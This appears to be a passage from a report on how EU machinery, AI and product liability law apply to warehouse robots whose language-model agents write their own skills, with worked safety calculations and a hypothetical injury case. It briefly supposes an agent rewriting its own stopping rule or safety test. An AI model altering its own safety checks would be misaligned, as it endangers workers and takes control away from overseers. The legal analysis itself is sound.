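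Another part of the regulation uses narrower wording to define when a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products, must be involved. It covers systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches" that ensure *safety functions*, meaning functions that protect against a risk. Lifting goods is not a safety function, so a robot can probably learn any number of lifting skills without this outside assessment if conventional software stops its arm when a person comes close. It is much less clear whether the assessment is required if the agent can rewrite the stopping rule, because the agent's language model came from machine learning but the rule itself is ordinary code.

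In his slides *Regulierte Intelligenz* (2025), Gorenflos López of the German machinery association VDMA quotes the regulation's exemption from outside assessment for software that can neither learn nor evolve and only carries out set automated functions. He notes that there are many gradations between such software and a system that learns freely. Even when outside assessment is necessary, it may cover little of the robot. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery advise assessing only the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine.

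Official guidance has not settled what the law requires of a robot that keeps learning. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, experts endorsed the first four chapters of the European Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, but the drafts on AI safety functions still lacked full agreement in October. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding even when it is finished.

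### When a new skill amounts to a substantial modification

Someone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. A change to software can count, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
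4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Four invented lifting skills show how high this threshold is, assuming that the manufacturer planned for none of them:

| New skill | Substantial? |
|---|---|
| Grips the same boxes more securely | No, because the risk does not rise |
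| Moves boxes faster, but existing sensors and brakes still protect people | No, because no new protection is necessary |
| Swings sacks into an aisle, which now needs a sensor connected to the safety controller | Yes |
| Lifts heavier loads at full reach, so the robot needs a counterweight | Yes |

For the last row, suppose the robot's base weighs 80 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres inside the edge it would tip over. The arm holds the load 0.9 metres beyond that edge. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the base resists tipping with a moment of 80 × 0.3 = 24 kilogram-metres. A 15-kilogram load produces an opposing moment of 13.5 kilogram-metres, but a 30-kilogram load produces 27, which is enough to tip the robot.

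A robot that stayed within its permitted task and space would never run either of the last two skills. The definition matters when those limits fail, or when someone loosens them so the robot can do more.

The hardest question is when a manufacturer counts as having foreseen a change. A company that sells a robot designed to write its own skills has foreseen that the robot will change. If that is enough, hardly any learned skill could be a substantial modification, and the original manufacturer would remain responsible. If the manufacturer must have foreseen the particular kind of skill, a sack-lifting routine on a robot sold to handle boxes could be a substantial modification. The second reading fits better with the duty to assess foreseeable hazards before sale, because a manufacturer cannot assess everything the robot may learn.

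The regulation also refers to a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and a robot is neither. When an agent writes a skill overnight, that person might be the company that switched learning on, the one that approved the skill or the one that built the agent, but the regulation does not specify which.

### The AI Act's rule on planned changes

Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it was not part of the provider's initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A change can qualify even if it creates no need for new guards. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

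This exemption no longer applies directly to machinery. Since July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act cover high-risk AI in machinery, and the article containing the exemption is not one of them. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, based on the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The European Union's list of provisions to carry over also omits the article with the exemption. A robot manufacturer would therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

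The new requirements will cover only AI that counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) equated high-risk AI in machinery with self-evolving systems that ensure safety functions. That view was preliminary, but it suggests that a library containing only lifting skills could also fall outside the new requirements.

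### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical device law has a more developed procedure for planned changes. Since late 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

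These plans do not cover warehouse robots, but a similar plan for one might read:

```
Changes allowed:  new ways to grip closed boxes of up to 15 kg,
                  inside the existing work area and speed limit
Test:             no drops in 500 simulated and 60 real lifts,
                  including worn gripper pads and off-centre loads
Never allowed:    changes to safety software or to this test
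If a load drops:  restore the previous skill on every robot
```

The plan would have to state in advance the range of tasks and the evidence required for a new skill, but not the code itself. Even after 60 real lifts without a drop, the true drop rate could be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Errors by whoever or whatever judges the results would also make the test less reliable.

The FDA expects a plan for changes to describe specific ones that the manufacturer can verify. A plan that let a robot "learn new manipulation skills" would be far too broad. To comply, the manufacturer would have to limit how an open-ended skill library could grow.

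### What ISO 10218 adds

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition replaced one from 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application, including the gripper, the load and the surrounding workspace. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows a standard on the EU's official list is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

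ISO 10218 does not offer an equivalent of the FDA's plans for skills that a robot writes itself. It relies on a risk assessment of the application and on safety functions that work whatever the task program does. One of these functions keeps a minimum distance between robot and person. In simplified form, the distance is:

```
distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time)
           + robot's speed × reaction time
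           + robot's braking distance
           + allowances for measurement errors and reach
```

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.4 seconds. Without the allowances, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. If a new skill lifts a heavier load and the robot needs 0.7 seconds to brake, the distance grows to 1.28 + 0.1 + 0.35 = 1.73 metres.

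A skill can therefore make a safety setting wrong without changing the safety software. The correct response is to increase the distance or forbid the heavier load. Increasing the distance changes a number but adds no protective device, so the skill may not count as a substantial modification, even though a worker's safety depends on the distance.

### Liability for a product that learns

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation after an injury, whereas the rules described so far cover what a manufacturer must do to sell a safe machine. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product. It works through national laws and applies to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

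A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control can continue after sale, for example if the manufacturer can still supply updates. Someone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer.

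The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the Machinery Regulation could therefore help an injured worker win a claim.

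### One injury in a warehouse

Suppose a manufacturer delivers two robots to a warehouse in March 2027. Robot A's agent writes a skill, `lift_sack`, that grips a sack by its top seam. The skill passes its tests, and the warehouse's software copies it to robot B, whose gripper pads are worn. A sack slips from robot B's gripper and injures a worker.

The manufacturer is the most obvious target for a product liability claim. It sold a robot that writes skills, and the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be designed to keep a machine from dropping what it holds. The worker could argue that the robot should have checked its grip or refused an untested load. The manufacturer could reply that its robots were safe when delivered and that the warehouse copied the skill without its consent. That reply is weaker if the manufacturer supplied the sharing software or encouraged customers to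 use it.

The warehouse may be liable as the worker's employer, depending on national law. In many countries, accident insurance pays the worker and limits claims against the employer. The warehouse could also have the duties of a manufacturer if it made a substantial modification. Copying `lift_sack` may not qualify, because the remedy could be new gripper pads or a better skill rather than new guards. It is easier to identify a company that made the change on robot B, where the skill was installed as software, than on robot A, which learned it.

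The supplier of the language model could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the robot defective, since the directive's definition of a component includes software and some digital services. But a general model that writes one bad function among thousands is not obviously defective, and it was the robot's harness that kept that function. The Machinery Regulation does not yet apply, so no court has applied it to such a case.

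Suppose the warehouse had downloaded `lift_sack` from a skill store. Jena and colleagues describe one such store, UniStore, run by the robot maker Unitree, where customers can install motions on different robot models with one tap. These motions are fixed recordings that do not adapt to the object, so downloading one does not in itself make a robot self-evolving. A recording can still be dangerous on a robot with a different reach or a weaker grip. Jena and colleagues list provenance and safety verification among the unsolved problems of such stores.

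If the robot's manufacturer runs the store, it will find it hard to argue that the download was unplanned or outside its control. If the store is independent, more responsibility could fall on the skill's developer or on the warehouse that installed it. A lifting skill sold separately is probably not a "safety component" under the Machinery Regulation, since its purpose is to move goods, so its developer would not have the duties that come with selling one. The developer could still be liable for defective software under the Product Liability Directive, but the directive's introduction excludes mere information and source code as such. It is therefore unclear whether the directive would cover written advice that a store sells for a robot's language model to follow.
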